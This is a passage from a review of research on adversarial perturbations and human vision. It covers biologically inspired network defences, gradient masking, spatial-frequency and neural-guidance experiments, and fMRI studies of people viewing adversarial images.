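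A filter that erases every small change but lets large ones through would also produce that exception, with mistakes under heavy noise but none close to the clean image. The threshold in the sparse coding example does this for one pattern, within limits. So the flat-boundary formula can't rule out a filter of the kind Kim and colleagues propose. Simple blurring, by contrast, can't bend a flat boundary. It removes some of the noise along with the perturbation, and the lower error rate in the formula already accounts for this.

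Ford and colleagues have a second result that needs no assumption about the boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, of all the sets of errors that contain a given share μ of the noisy copies, one with a flat boundary gives the largest median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error. So for any classifier with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, with or without a filter, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. This guarantee covers only images that already contain noise of length 39, so the clean photograph could still be far from any error.

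In principle, the inequality extends to people, because it concerns sets of images and doesn't depend on what classifies them. Ford and colleagues, however, tested only artificial networks. The mathematics requires each picture to be either an error or not, whereas a person may name the same picture correctly on one trial and wrongly on the next. If someone makes 1% errors in noise because of lapses of attention or slips of the finger, there may be no picture that they reliably get wrong, and so no set of errors for the inequality to apply to. To apply the result to people, an experimenter would need to show the same noisy pictures repeatedly and count only those that people consistently misidentify.

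The distance also depends on the noise level at which such errors appear. Ford and colleagues note that networks are much worse than people at recognising noisy images, so the distances for people should be larger. If consistent errors reached 1% only at σ = 0.5, for example, a flat boundary would be 1.16 away from the clean image. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 picture, a change of that size is still less than one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

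## Candidate filters in the eye and primary visual cortex, tested inside artificial networks

Kim and colleagues used the gradient of only the network that followed their simulated retina and cortex, so they never attacked the simulation directly. Two other groups ran a stricter test in 2020. Each built features of primate vision into a network and computed perturbations using the gradient of the whole system, including those features.

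### Uneven sampling and receptive fields of several sizes

The eye samples a picture unevenly. Cones, the photoreceptors people use in daylight, are about 27 seconds of arc (0.0075 degrees) apart at the centre of gaze and farther apart elsewhere. Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues imitated this in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* by resampling each photograph around a fixation point, the spot an eye would be aimed at. The network received many samples from near that point and few from the edges. They averaged the network's scores over five fixation points.

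They also built a network based on V1, where neurons covering the same spot have receptive fields (the parts of the visual field they respond to) of several sizes. Around each fixation point, the network took square crops 40, 80, 160 and 240 pixels wide and shrank the larger ones to 40 by 40, so the smallest crop kept the fine detail and the largest showed most of the picture coarsely. A separate branch of the network processed each crop, and a final layer combined the results.

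One baseline was a standard ResNet. Another applied a standard network to five regions of the image and averaged the scores, to check whether averaging alone would help. Most attacks used five-step projected gradient descent (PGD). At perturbation limits up to 0.02, or about 5/255, the two mechanisms raised accuracy by 0 to 30 percentage points over the better baseline, depending on the images and the attack.

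At larger perturbation limits, the biological mechanisms made no significant difference. On CIFAR-10, every network without adversarial training fell to about 0% accuracy at a limit of 0.05, and an adversarially trained network did better than both biological ones. On clean ImageNet images, the network with uneven sampling scored 62.9%, against 61.3% for the better baseline, while the network with several crop sizes dropped to 56.3%.

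Ablations by Vuyyuru and colleagues, which removed or changed one component at a time, suggest that uneven sampling does not protect the network simply by discarding detail. When they shrank and re-enlarged the images evenly, which also discards detail, the network did worse under attack than the better baseline. They speculate that uneven sampling leads the network to learn larger-scale features during training, and that these are harder to perturb. If so, the sampling protects the network more by changing what it learns than by filtering its input, which is closer to the different-features reading.

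For the network with several crop sizes, blurring alone gave a small gain. A single branch with the largest crop gave more, and the four crops together gave the most. Splitting a network into branches without varying the scale gave no benefit.

### A simulated V1 in front of a standard network

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues first measured how well each of 30 networks predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1. The networks that predicted V1 better also tended to be more accurate under weak white-box attacks (r = 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks).

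To find out whether a more realistic V1 would cause the robustness, they replaced the first block of a standard network with a fixed model of V1. It has 512 model cells at each of 56 by 56 positions and works in three stages:

1. **Gabor filters.** A Gabor filter is a patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges. Its output is large where the image contains an edge or stripes of the same orientation and fineness. The researchers drew the orientations, sizes and stripe widths from measurements of primate V1.
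2. **Simple and complex cells.** Half the cells are simple cells, which pass on positive filter outputs and set negative ones to zero. The other half are complex cells. Each combines the squared outputs of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, so it responds to stripes wherever exactly the light and dark bars fall.
3. **Noise.** A real V1 neuron fires a different number of spikes each time the same picture appears, with a variance about equal to the mean. The model therefore turns a response r into r + √r · z, where z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution.

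The model represents a 25 ms window in which the average response is 0.324 spikes, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57 spikes, well above the average response. The noise is present during both training and testing.

Dapello and colleagues trained the rest of the network, usually a ResNet50, on ImageNet in the ordinary way. They then attacked the whole system with PGD, using l-infinity limits of 1/1020 and 1/255, l2 limits of 0.15 and 0.6, and two l1 limits. These perturbations are very small. A change of 1/1020 is a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to record.

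The table gives the average accuracy over the six attacks, with the ablated versions worked out from the differences that Dapello and colleagues report.

| Network | Under attack | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet50 | 16.4% | 75.6% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | 52.3% | 62.4% |
| With the full V1 model | 51.1% | 71.7% |
| Gabor settings drawn evenly, not from V1 data | 51.5% | 71.2% |
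| No filters for fine stripes | 47.3% | 67.0% |
| No filters for coarse stripes | 49.5% | 71.8% |
| No complex cells | 46.6% | 72.5% |
| No simple cells | 49.1% | 69.6% |
| No noise | 20.5% | 74.3% |

At these sizes, the V1 model protected the network about as well as adversarial training did, and it lowered accuracy on clean images much less. Nearly all of the protection depended on the noise. Without it, the filters and cells raised the standard network's accuracy under attack by only about 4 points.

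Noise alone didn't produce the full improvement either. When the researchers added the same kind of noise to the first block of a standard ResNet50, without the V1 features, they got less than half of the improvement, measured over attacks and ordinary image corruptions together.

The exact tuning of the filters made no measurable difference to accuracy under attack, but it seems to matter more for ordinary corruptions such as blur. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) found that a version with realistic filter settings was 8.7% more robust to corruptions, in relative terms, than one with evenly drawn settings.

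### How noise can hide a gradient

A result that depends so heavily on noise needs checking, because noise can make an attack fail without making the network more robust. This is a form of gradient masking, in which a damaging perturbation exists near the image but the gradient doesn't lead the attacker to it. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists three ways this can happen. Operations such as rounding can leave the gradient without useful values ("shattered"), randomness can change it from one run to the next ("stochastic"), and long chains of computation can make it extremely small or extremely large ("vanishing" or "exploding").

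In the stochastic case, suppose that raising a certain pixel value raises the loss, with a true gradient of 1, but noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 5 to each measurement of that gradient. A single measurement has the right sign only 58% of the time, compared with 74% for the average of 10 measurements and 98% for the average of 100. An attacker who takes one measurement per step therefore wastes much of the permitted change, and the network looks more robust than it is.

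Dapello and colleagues took precautions against this. They wrote the noise as r + √r · z, which keeps the gradient well defined because z is a fixed number once drawn. They also averaged 10 gradients at every step of the attack. The gradients evidently carried useful information, because accuracy fell steadily as they raised the limit, eventually to 0%, and attacks with more steps did more damage.

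In a more direct test, they trained the network with noise as before, then switched the noise off for both the attack and the classification. This gave the attacker an exact, repeatable gradient, so randomness could no longer mask it. The network kept more than half of its gain over the standard ResNet50, and the rest depended on noise being present during the attack. The test doesn't rule out other kinds of masking, but the checks on attack size and step count make them less likely.

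Most of the benefit therefore came from training with noise. Later layers that always receive noisy input can't rely on tiny differences in V1 activity, so they learn to use larger ones, which makes small perturbations less effective. But this isn't filtering in the sense of early suppression, because the noise doesn't remove the perturbation from the V1 activity.

Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tested this idea in a small network trained on greyscale pictures of clothing. They measured how attacks changed the activity in one layer, then added noise that was strongest in the directions of those changes and retrained the later layers on clean images. With perturbations limited to 0.10, the network classified 54% of images correctly under a strong version of PGD. With independent noise in each unit, accuracy was 37% when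 the noise strength varied between units and 26% when it was the same in every unit.

Noise shaped using images with ordinary random noise worked almost as well as noise shaped using attacked images, so an animal wouldn't need to have seen adversarial images to benefit. But the method needs matched pairs of clean and altered images, and Preble and colleagues accept that a brain would have to shape its noise in some other way. Adversarial training still did better, scoring 74% against 57% under standard PGD of the same size.

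Vuyyuru and colleagues also checked for gradient masking, although their two mechanisms add no noise when the network classifies an image. PGD did at least as much damage as a single-step attack, and perturbations computed on the network itself did far more damage than ones transferred from a standard ResNet. Increasing the number of steps, up to 1,000, barely lowered accuracy further. With an unlimited perturbation, accuracy fell to zero, as it should, since the attacker can then replace the whole picture.

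Recent re-evaluations of other defences show that a standard attack can make a defence look much more robust than it is. Boytsov (2025) built an ensemble of networks that used randomness and a gradient-masking front end. On CIFAR-10, at a limit of 8/255, it scored 90.8% under AutoAttack, a widely used battery of attacks, but 18.2% under an attack designed for that defence. *Ensemble everything everywhere* proposed a defence that classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, which resembles a mixture of the two 2020 ideas. Although attacks on it produced patterns that looked like the target class, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) concluded that the defence masked gradients and was not robust.

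### Later versions of the V1 model and larger perturbations

The V1 gains have held up better under closer checking, but only for very small perturbations. In *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) retrained a slightly modified version of the network and tested it at perturbation limits up to 16/255. They also put a model of the retina and lateral geniculate nucleus in front of V1. This model's filters respond to a spot of light and are inhibited by light around it, and further stages adjust for overall brightness and local contrast. The model also has its own noise, which is weaker than the noise in V1.

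| Perturbation limit | Standard ResNet50 | With V1 model | With retina, geniculate and V1 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 72.9% | 70.4% |
| 1/1020 | 23.4% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| 1/255 | 0.4% | 30.4% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 16/255 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The improvement is large at 1/255, from 0.4% to 38.8%, but almost disappears at 4/255. The best robust network that Reznik and colleagues tested still classified 62.3% of images correctly under attacks at 4/255. The V1 model's original average of 51.1% was close to that of adversarial training only because Dapello and colleagues had left out larger perturbations.

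Piper and colleagues repeated the checks for gradient masking on 500 images. Averaging 64 gradients instead of 10 lowered accuracy only slightly, and attack steps beyond about 32 did little further damage. Gradient masking therefore probably doesn't explain much of the gain at 1/255.

Their ablations suggest that V1 is less important than it seemed in 2020. Under the six weakest attacks, the full system scored 53.8%. Removing the V1 model lowered this only to 51.8%, while removing the noise from the retina and geniculate model lowered it to 48.5%, even though the researchers increased the V1 noise to compensate. Removing the adjustment for brightness or contrast had little effect. The effective versions all have a fixed, noisy stage near the input, and it may not matter much whether that stage resembles V1.

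Other teams are adding more biological detail. Mohammed (2025) added surround modulation, in which stimuli around a neuron's receptive field change its response, and reported better robustness to attacks. Piper and colleagues' ablations are a reason to compare such additions with simpler noisy stages before attributing any gain in robustness to biological detail.

### Electrical coupling between photoreceptors

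Gap junctions are channels that let current flow directly between neighbouring cells. Yue and colleagues modelled a grid of photoreceptors, one per pixel, each joined to its neighbours above, below and on either side. The voltage V of each cell follows

c · dV/dt = −g(leak) · (V − E) + Σ g(gap) · (V(neighbour) − V) + I

where c is the cell's capacitance, E its resting level, I the current due to light, and the two g terms are conductances, which measure how easily current flows. A cell with a higher voltage than its neighbours loses current to them, so small local differences fade.

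The equation gives the size of this effect once the voltages have settled. If the light current rises by ΔI in every cell, no current flows between them and each voltage rises by ΔI / g(leak). If the current instead rises by ΔI in some cells and falls by ΔI in the others, in a checkerboard pattern, each cell has four neighbours with the opposite change, and its voltage changes by only ΔI / (g(leak) + 8 · g(gap)). With a leak of 1.4 nanosiemens (nS) and a coupling of 5 nS, both taken from the paper, the voltage change in the checkerboard is 3.4% as large as in the uniform case. With a coupling of 0.5 nS, it is 26% as large.

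Yue and colleagues passed greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures through this filter before classifying them with a standard network. With the filter, three network designs reached 47.5%, 68.4% and 43.6% accuracy under PGD with a limit of 0.03, about 8/255. With JPEG compression or coarser pixel values instead, accuracy was only about 10%. Training on pictures with randomly blackened and whitened pixels raised accuracy with the filter to 83.1%, 69.1% and 85.0%.

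To get these scores, the researchers took the same shortcut as Kim and colleagues, computing each perturbation without the filter in the gradient and then passing the perturbed image through the filter. When they rewrote the filter as a 600-step recurrent network and included it in the gradient, the gain in robustness disappeared. They concluded that gap junctions probably work by masking the gradient.

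Yue and colleagues suggest that the protection could still be real in people, because the retina receives no feedback from the cortex. But an attacker with a good enough model of the retina could compute the gradient without that feedback. The lack of feedback therefore doesn't protect the eye against worst-case perturbations, although the filter might still weaken perturbations made for other systems.

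The scale of the pictures raises another doubt. With one cone per pixel at the spacing of the centre of gaze, a 32-pixel picture would be about a quarter of a degree wide, half the width of the full moon. In a 224-pixel photograph that fills 8 degrees, each pixel is almost five cones wide. The same 5 nS coupling would then reduce a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard to about a quarter of the strength of a uniform change, roughly what the 0.5 nS coupling does in the small pictures. With that weaker coupling, Yue and colleagues' network did not form, for most images, the enclosed region of correct answers that they credit for its robustness.

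### From a network to an eye

Uneven sampling, neural noise and gap junctions all exist in primates, and the experiments show that each can reduce the effect of some perturbations on a network, so they are candidates for explaining human robustness. But adversarial training also makes networks robust, and it has no known biological counterpart. Showing that a mechanism makes a network more robust is therefore weak evidence that it explains robustness in people.

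Making a network more like V1 doesn't settle whether human vision filters out adversarial perturbations either. Dapello and colleagues found that their model predicted V1 responses about equally well with and without noise, although its accuracy under attack differed by about 30 points between the two versions. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (Harrington and colleagues, 2023) measured how sharply the path of a network's activity bends over the frames of a video. Human vision appears to straighten such paths. In a network with the V1 model in front, the path became straighter up to V1, but once noise was added, it was far more bent than in the raw pixels. Adversarially trained networks had straighter paths. A realistic first stage therefore doesn't guarantee human-like processing later on.

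The network's collapse at 4/255 came from perturbations made for that network, whereas people usually see perturbations made for other systems. The collapse therefore doesn't show that V1 noise would fail to protect people against transferred perturbations of that size. Vuyyuru and colleagues suggest that their two mechanisms may partly explain human robustness to small perturbations, and that a separate mechanism may detect large ones as something odd in the picture. They didn't test either idea on people.

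Noise in particular may protect a person less than it protects the model, because the model classifies a picture from a single 25 ms sample. Adding up spikes for longer reduces the effect of independent noise, as with the spike counts in Kim and colleagues' relay. Over a full second, the noise would fall from nearly twice the average V1 response to about a quarter of it, so a brain could recover differences that the model loses.

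## Spatial frequency as the filter: tests in networks aligned with human cortex

Several mechanisms in the last section weaken fine detail. If adversarial perturbations consist mostly of fine detail, they would barely affect a visual system that makes little use of it, even if no mechanism evolved to remove them.

Spatial frequency measures the fineness of detail as the number of times a pattern of light and dark stripes repeats over a given distance. Any image is a sum of these patterns, called gratings, and the Fourier transform calculates which ones it contains. Each cycle of a grating is one light stripe and one dark stripe. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the finest grating alternates light and dark pixels, which makes 112 cycles per image. At 3.5 cycles per image, each cycle covers 64 pixels, so gratings this coarse carry only the broad layout of the picture. An octave is a doubling of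 frequency, for example from 28 to 56 cycles per image.

### How much fine detail the eye passes on

The optics of the eye blur an image before it reaches the photoreceptors, and later processing weakens fine detail further. The contrast sensitivity function describes the combined effect by giving, for each spatial frequency, the inverse of the lowest contrast at which a person can detect a grating. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that when an image appears only briefly, the eye and early visual system act roughly as a low-pass filter, which keeps coarse structure and weakens fine detail.

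One study compared a large network with people who saw each image for 200 ms, followed by a noise pattern. Blurring the network's input made its mistakes more like people's. Error consistency, which measures how much more often than chance two observers fail on the same images, rose from 0.28 to 0.37 between the network and people, compared with an average of 0.43 between people. The best blur, with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels, closely matched human contrast sensitivity at 200 ms. A filter optimized by an algorithm also kept mainly low frequencies. But the mistakes were on distorted photographs, silhouettes and sketches, so the experiment doesn't show that the same blur protects people from adversarial perturbations.

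How much detail the eye loses also depends on the viewing distance. At the 8-degree picture size considered earlier, each pixel of a 224-pixel photograph is several cones wide, so the eye's limited resolution would not remove even the finest grating, though people may need more contrast to see it than to see a coarser one.

### Perturbations at low frequencies

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, proposed that robust networks are robust partly because they rely more on low frequencies. The team searched for the smallest perturbations that would fool each of 17 networks trained on CIFAR-10. For standard networks these perturbations were mostly high-frequency, while for robust networks they were larger and contained more low frequencies. Blurring a standard network's input images also made the network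 more robust.

A blur can't protect against coarse perturbations, though. In an image 224 pixels wide, a blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels reduces a grating's amplitude from 8/255 to 0.5/255 if the grating has 56 cycles per image, but only to 7.7/255 if it has 7. An attacker who knows about the blur can therefore use coarser perturbations.

Even without a blur, perturbations need not be fine-grained. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) found that the frequencies of adversarial examples depend on the dataset, and they call it a misconception that these examples are high-frequency noise. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, were much more vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations than to high-frequency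 ones. Insensitivity to fine detail could explain why people resist some perturbations made for other systems, but it would not protect them against every small perturbation.

### The one-octave band that people rely on

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, found that people recognise objects using a narrow band of middle frequencies. Their method, critical band masking, originated in research on hearing. It adds noise to one frequency band at a time, on the principle that noise in a band disrupts recognition only if recognition depends on that band. The experiment had four steps:

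1. The researchers turned 1,100 ImageNet photographs grey and reduced their contrast to 20%.
2. They added noise confined to one of seven octave-wide bands, at one of four strengths, and left some photographs without noise.
3. Fourteen people, with no time limit, chose which of 16 categories each picture belonged to.
4. For each band, the researchers found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%, then fitted a bell-shaped curve to these thresholds.

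The bandwidth is the width of the curve at half its height. For people it was 1.00 octave, from about 28 to 56 cycles per image, or 4 to 8 pixels per pair of stripes. Earlier experiments had found similarly narrow bands for recognising letters and detecting gratings. The 76 networks tested the same way had much wider bands, from 2.3 octaves to almost 6, so noise that didn't affect people still disrupted the networks.

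This result fits the different-features reading better than the early-suppression reading. People can plainly see strong, coarse noise outside the band, so their visual system has not removed it. They can still name the object behind it because recognition doesn't depend on those frequencies.

The band is hard to reconcile with the blur that best matched human errors in the experiment by Wolff and colleagues. In a 224-pixel image, that blur would reduce a grating at 28 cycles per image to about 15% of its amplitude and one at 56 cycles to less than 0.1%, removing most of the human band. Viewing time may explain some of the difference, since one group of people saw each picture for 200 ms and the other could look for as long as they liked. Subramanian and colleagues also note that adding noise to a band and filtering it out give different results in people. The 28-to-56 band therefore describes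 recognition in noise and may not apply to every way of viewing a picture.

Their data don't support their further suggestion that networks with narrower bands might be more robust to attacks. Across all the networks, bandwidth did not significantly predict accuracy under PGD. Among adversarially trained networks, the width, centre and peak sensitivity of the band together explained 66% of the variation in accuracy under attack, but the more robust networks had wider bands. Adversarial training made the networks' bandwidth less like people's. The attack allowed changes of 0.1 (about 26/255), and most networks without adversarial training did so badly that differences between them would have been hard to detect.

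Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, repeated the comparison on 48 networks that had the same design and differed only in training. They concluded that the band explains little about how well a network handles altered or unfamiliar images, but their text is inconsistent about whether wider bands go with more or less adversarial robustness. A preference for low frequencies predicted adversarial robustness more clearly, but among adversarially trained networks, robustness declined again once this preference became too strong.

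### Training networks to match human visual cortex

Training networks on brain activity is a more direct way to study the robustness of human vision. In a method called neural guidance, a network simultaneously learns to classify photographs and to reproduce the fMRI responses of one area of human visual cortex. In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (2024), Shao, Ma and colleagues used responses from a participant who had viewed nearly 10,000 photographs in a scanner.

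That is too few photographs to train a good classifier, so the researchers first trained a separate network for each brain area to predict its response to any image. They then froze these predictors and used them to guide new networks, which learned to minimise

classification loss + α · ‖h(x) − g(x)‖²

Here g(x) is the predicted response of the brain area to image x, h(x) is the guided network's approximation of that response, and α weights the match between the two. Neural guidance changes what the whole network learns, whereas the V1 front ends described earlier fix the network's first stage.

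The seven areas were V1, V2, V4 and four later regions: the lateral occipital (LO), ventral occipital (VO), posterior parahippocampal (PHC) and temporal-occipital (TO) areas. Guidance by any of them made networks more robust to white-box PGD, and later areas generally helped more. V1 and V2 improved robustness by about the same amount, V4 improved it more, LO, VO and PHC more still, and TO the most.

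Four control networks were about equally vulnerable to attack. One had no guidance, and another learned to match an untrained predictor with random weights. The other two used the real V1 and TO predictors, but the researchers shuffled the images so that each predicted response came from a different photograph than the one being classified. Robustness therefore required predicted responses that matched the images, not just an extra training target or a signal with the general statistics of brain activity.

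The areas ranked in the same order with other attacks, with CIFAR-100 photographs, in a captioning task and in data from three other participants. The guided networks also resisted perturbations computed on the unguided network better than the controls did. Networks smoothed by a conventional training penalty resisted these perturbations less well than guided networks with similarly smooth outputs.

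Moving up the visual hierarchy may not fully explain the improvement from V1 to TO. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the TO responses had less noise and that the TO predictor was more accurate, which might explain why TO ranked first. TO also overlaps a region better known for processing motion. Because fMRI is slow, the V1 responses may include feedback from later areas, which would make V1 guidance look more effective than it would be with the early V1 signal alone.

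### Whether low frequencies explain the benefit of guidance

Li and colleagues developed their low-frequency proposal from similar experiments with animals. They found that the smallest perturbation that fooled a network trained to match mouse V1 averaged 3.09/255, compared with 1.34/255 for an ordinary network. Half the power of these perturbations lay below 0.32 cycles per pixel, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary network, so the more robust network was more sensitive to low frequencies.

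The evidence was weaker for a network trained on monkey V1. The smallest effective change rose from 1.93/255 to 2.64/255, but the half-power point barely changed, from 0.316 to 0.306. A second test used hybrid images that combined the coarse content of one photograph with the fine content of another. The monkey-guided network relied more on coarse content than its baseline did, but the shift was smaller than for the mouse-guided network.

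The relationship also appears when the comparison starts from robustness. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that robust networks had preferred spatial frequencies closer to those of macaque V1 than non-robust networks did.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested whether a preference for low frequencies, or for the band found by Subramanian and colleagues, explains the robustness of networks guided by human cortex. They used PGD attacks to measure which frequencies each network relied on, since the perturbations should have most of their power at the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive.

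The researchers computed perturbations of up to 4/255 for each network and kept those that turned a correct answer into a wrong one, about 1,900 per network. They then used a Fourier transform to measure the share of each perturbation's power in each frequency band. To measure robustness, they attacked the networks at several perturbation limits and combined the accuracies into one score. They compared seven guided and three control networks with the unguided baseline, and calculated how closely the changes in power share tracked the gains in robustness.

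| Frequency band (cycles per image) | Width of a pair of stripes | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | More than 64 pixels | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | 16 to 32 pixels | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (human band) | 4 to 8 pixels | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | 2 to 4 pixels | −0.81 |

A positive correlation means that perturbations for the more robust networks had a larger share of their power in that band. With ten networks, a rank correlation of 0.98 means that the two rankings differ by only two swaps of neighbouring networks. The pattern also held for other perturbation sizes and another attack method.

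These correlations are consistent with guidance working by directing networks to the frequencies people use, but they don't establish it. The seven guided networks form a single series, and several properties change together along it. Guidance by later areas also tends to make networks rely more on shape than on texture, and makes their outputs change more smoothly as the image changes. Any property that increases along the series will correlate with robustness, even if it doesn't cause robustness.

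### Imposing the preferences directly

To separate cause from correlation, Shao and colleagues used phase scrambling to give new networks the frequency preferences without any brain data. Each grating in an image has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase, which determines where its light stripes fall. Objects are recognisable because gratings line up to form edges and shapes. Randomising the phases in a frequency band keeps the band's overall strength but destroys the structure that a network could learn from.

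In the main experiment, the researchers scrambled 30% or 50% of the training images, leaving only a chosen frequency band intact. They used three low-frequency ranges. One included only frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image, while the other two followed the gradual fall-off of a blur and so kept part of the human band. The researchers trained five networks per condition and tested them on attacked versions of ordinary photographs at seven perturbation limits from 1/255 to 7/255.

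| Structure left intact in the altered training images | Robustness compared with baseline |
|---|---|
| Human band only | Lower, and lower still with more altered images |
| One of three low-frequency ranges | About the same or slightly higher |
| Human band in some images, below 3.5 cycles in others | Lower |
| Everything except the human band | Lower |
| Everything except frequencies below 3.5 cycles | Lower by a larger amount |

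The perturbation spectra confirmed that the networks had acquired the intended preferences, but those that came to rely on the human band became less robust. Reliance on this band therefore does not produce robustness, even though the two had a correlation of 0.98 in the guided networks. If it did, robustness would have increased with the strength of the preference.

The result also counts against the idea that blurring helps because it preserves part of the human band. The blur Li and colleagues used, with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, keeps about half the amplitude at 28 cycles per image and 6% at 56. If preserving that part of the band explained the benefit, training on the human band alone should have helped at least as much, but it helped less.

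The evidence on low frequencies is less clear, because imposing them did help a little. To test whether they could explain the full benefit of guidance, the researchers trained more networks with nearly the same procedure they had used for the guided ones. In one low-frequency condition, the networks' frequency preference shifted about twice as far as in the guided networks, but robustness did not exceed that of any guided network. In another, the preference shifted up to four times as far, but robustness only matched that of the LO-guided network, whose preference had hardly changed. If low frequencies were the main cause, these much larger shifts should have improved robustness much more than guidance did.

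These interventions are stronger evidence than the correlations because the networks with and without an imposed preference otherwise had the same design and training procedure. They are still an imperfect test of the human band, because leaving only that band intact also scrambles the coarse structure, which the last row of the table suggests networks need to be robust. Some of the harm may come from that loss. The combined condition doesn't settle this, since each altered image kept only one of the two bands, so a network couldn't learn features that span both from those images. The experiment is better evidence that a preference for the human band is not enough to make a network robust than that the preference itself is harmful.

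Shao, Ren and colleagues' *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge*, an abstract for a vision science conference in May 2026, states that in every condition the imposed preferences "fail to improve adversarial robustness", but the group's full paper reports modest gains from low frequencies and concludes that they may make a limited contribution. The full paper's wording fits the phase-scrambling results better. The abstract's wording does fit a supplementary experiment in which the researchers filtered out frequencies instead of scrambling them. No condition improved robustness in that experiment, but filtering changed the networks' preferences less precisely than scrambling did.

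### What guidance may provide instead

Shao and colleagues suggest that imposing a frequency preference teaches a network which frequencies to use but not which information to extract from them. They used representational similarity analysis to compare how the networks and the brain represented 1,000 photographs. Most networks with an imposed preference were no more similar to V1, V4 or TO than the baseline was. One low-frequency condition was slightly more similar to V1 and V4 than the baseline was, but far less similar than the guided networks were.

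In *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, a 2025 revision of the neural guidance paper, Shao, Ma and colleagues propose that the benefit of guidance comes from the way the cortex groups images of the same category. They found that the responses to each category become more compact, and easier to separate with a flat boundary, in later visual areas. Networks trained to copy only this arrangement reproduced the general pattern, in which guidance by later areas gives greater robustness. On this account, the frequency preferences are a by-product, because features that help to separate categories happen to be more common in some frequency bands.

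Experiments on simulated visual development also suggest that blur is only part of the explanation. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025), Lu, Thorat and colleagues trained networks on images that gradually changed from a newborn's view to an adult's. The full programme made networks more resistant to attacks and raised their shape bias, the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when its shape and texture conflict, from 0.34 to 0.85. Simulating only the development of sharp vision raised shape bias to 0.41, and simulating only that of contrast sensitivity raised it to 0.73. These separate figures are for shape bias, so they don't show which part of the programme protected the networks from attacks.

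A fixed filter could still work differently from a learned preference. Neurons in the visual system may be tuned to certain frequencies because of how they are connected, and changing a network's training images doesn't reproduce that. Li and colleagues found that a fixed blur in front of a network improved robustness, but Shao and colleagues point out that such a layer also changes the gradients available to the attacker, which makes its benefit hard to interpret.

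The intervention also dealt with perturbations computed on the network being tested, so it addresses the worst-case question more than the transfer question. For the unguided network, the perturbations had more power at high frequencies than at low ones, and people make little use of the highest octave when recognising objects in noise. Frequency could therefore still help explain why people resist perturbations made for standard networks, even if it isn't the main reason guided networks are robust. The guided networks cannot show whether the cortex removes such a perturbation, because the scans used to train them recorded responses only to ordinary photographs.

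## What brain scans show when people view adversarial images

Two groups have used fMRI to scan people looking at adversarial images, and they came to different conclusions. Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, found small differences between brain responses to clean and perturbed pictures, and suggested that a later stage of vision corrects them. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that responses to perturbed photographs resembled responses to the originals in every region they examined. Both groups used representational similarity analysis, which compares the pattern of similarities among the same set of pictures across two conditions.

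| | Han and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 14 | 3 |
| Photographs | 48 | 40 |
| Network attacked | VGG19 | AlexNet |
| Width of picture | 9 degrees | 12 degrees |
| Time on screen | 300 ms | 2 s |
| Showings of each version | 2 | 10 |
| Regions | V1 to V4, lateral occipital cortex, fusiform gyrus | V1 to V4, lateral occipital cortex |

### Four versions of each picture

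Han's pictures showed human faces, animal faces, natural objects and artificial objects, 12 of each. Every picture came in a clean version, a version with random Gaussian noise and two versions made by white-box attacks on VGG19, both designed to make the network classify the picture as a gibbon. The attacks were PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack, which works on the raw class scores that the network later turns into probabilities.

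The limit for both attacks was 48 on the 0-to-255 scale, 1.5 times the limit Elsayed and colleagues used. The PGD attack first changed every value by a random amount between −48 and 48. It then took at most 20 steps of size 1, stopping as soon as VGG19 classified the image as "gibbon", so these steps moved no value by more than 20. If the team ran the attack as they describe it, the random change alone has an l2 size of about 42. The adversarial part adds at most 30, and stopping early reduces only this part.

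The PGD pictures therefore probably contained more random noise than adversarial signal, which makes the comparison with the Gaussian versions less clear. Han and colleagues matched the strength of the Gaussian noise to the attacks by eye, and report that VGG19 classified all 48 pictures as "gibbon" under every type of noise. That result is hard to explain for random noise, unless they selected noise patterns that happened to produce that label.

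In the scanner, people pressed a button whenever a picture belonged to the same broad category, animate or inanimate, as the one before. They were right 97.5% of the time for clean pictures, 97.7% for PGD, 96.6% for Carlini and Wagner and 99.2% for Gaussian noise. Average response times were between 0.66 and 0.68 seconds. None of these differences was significant.
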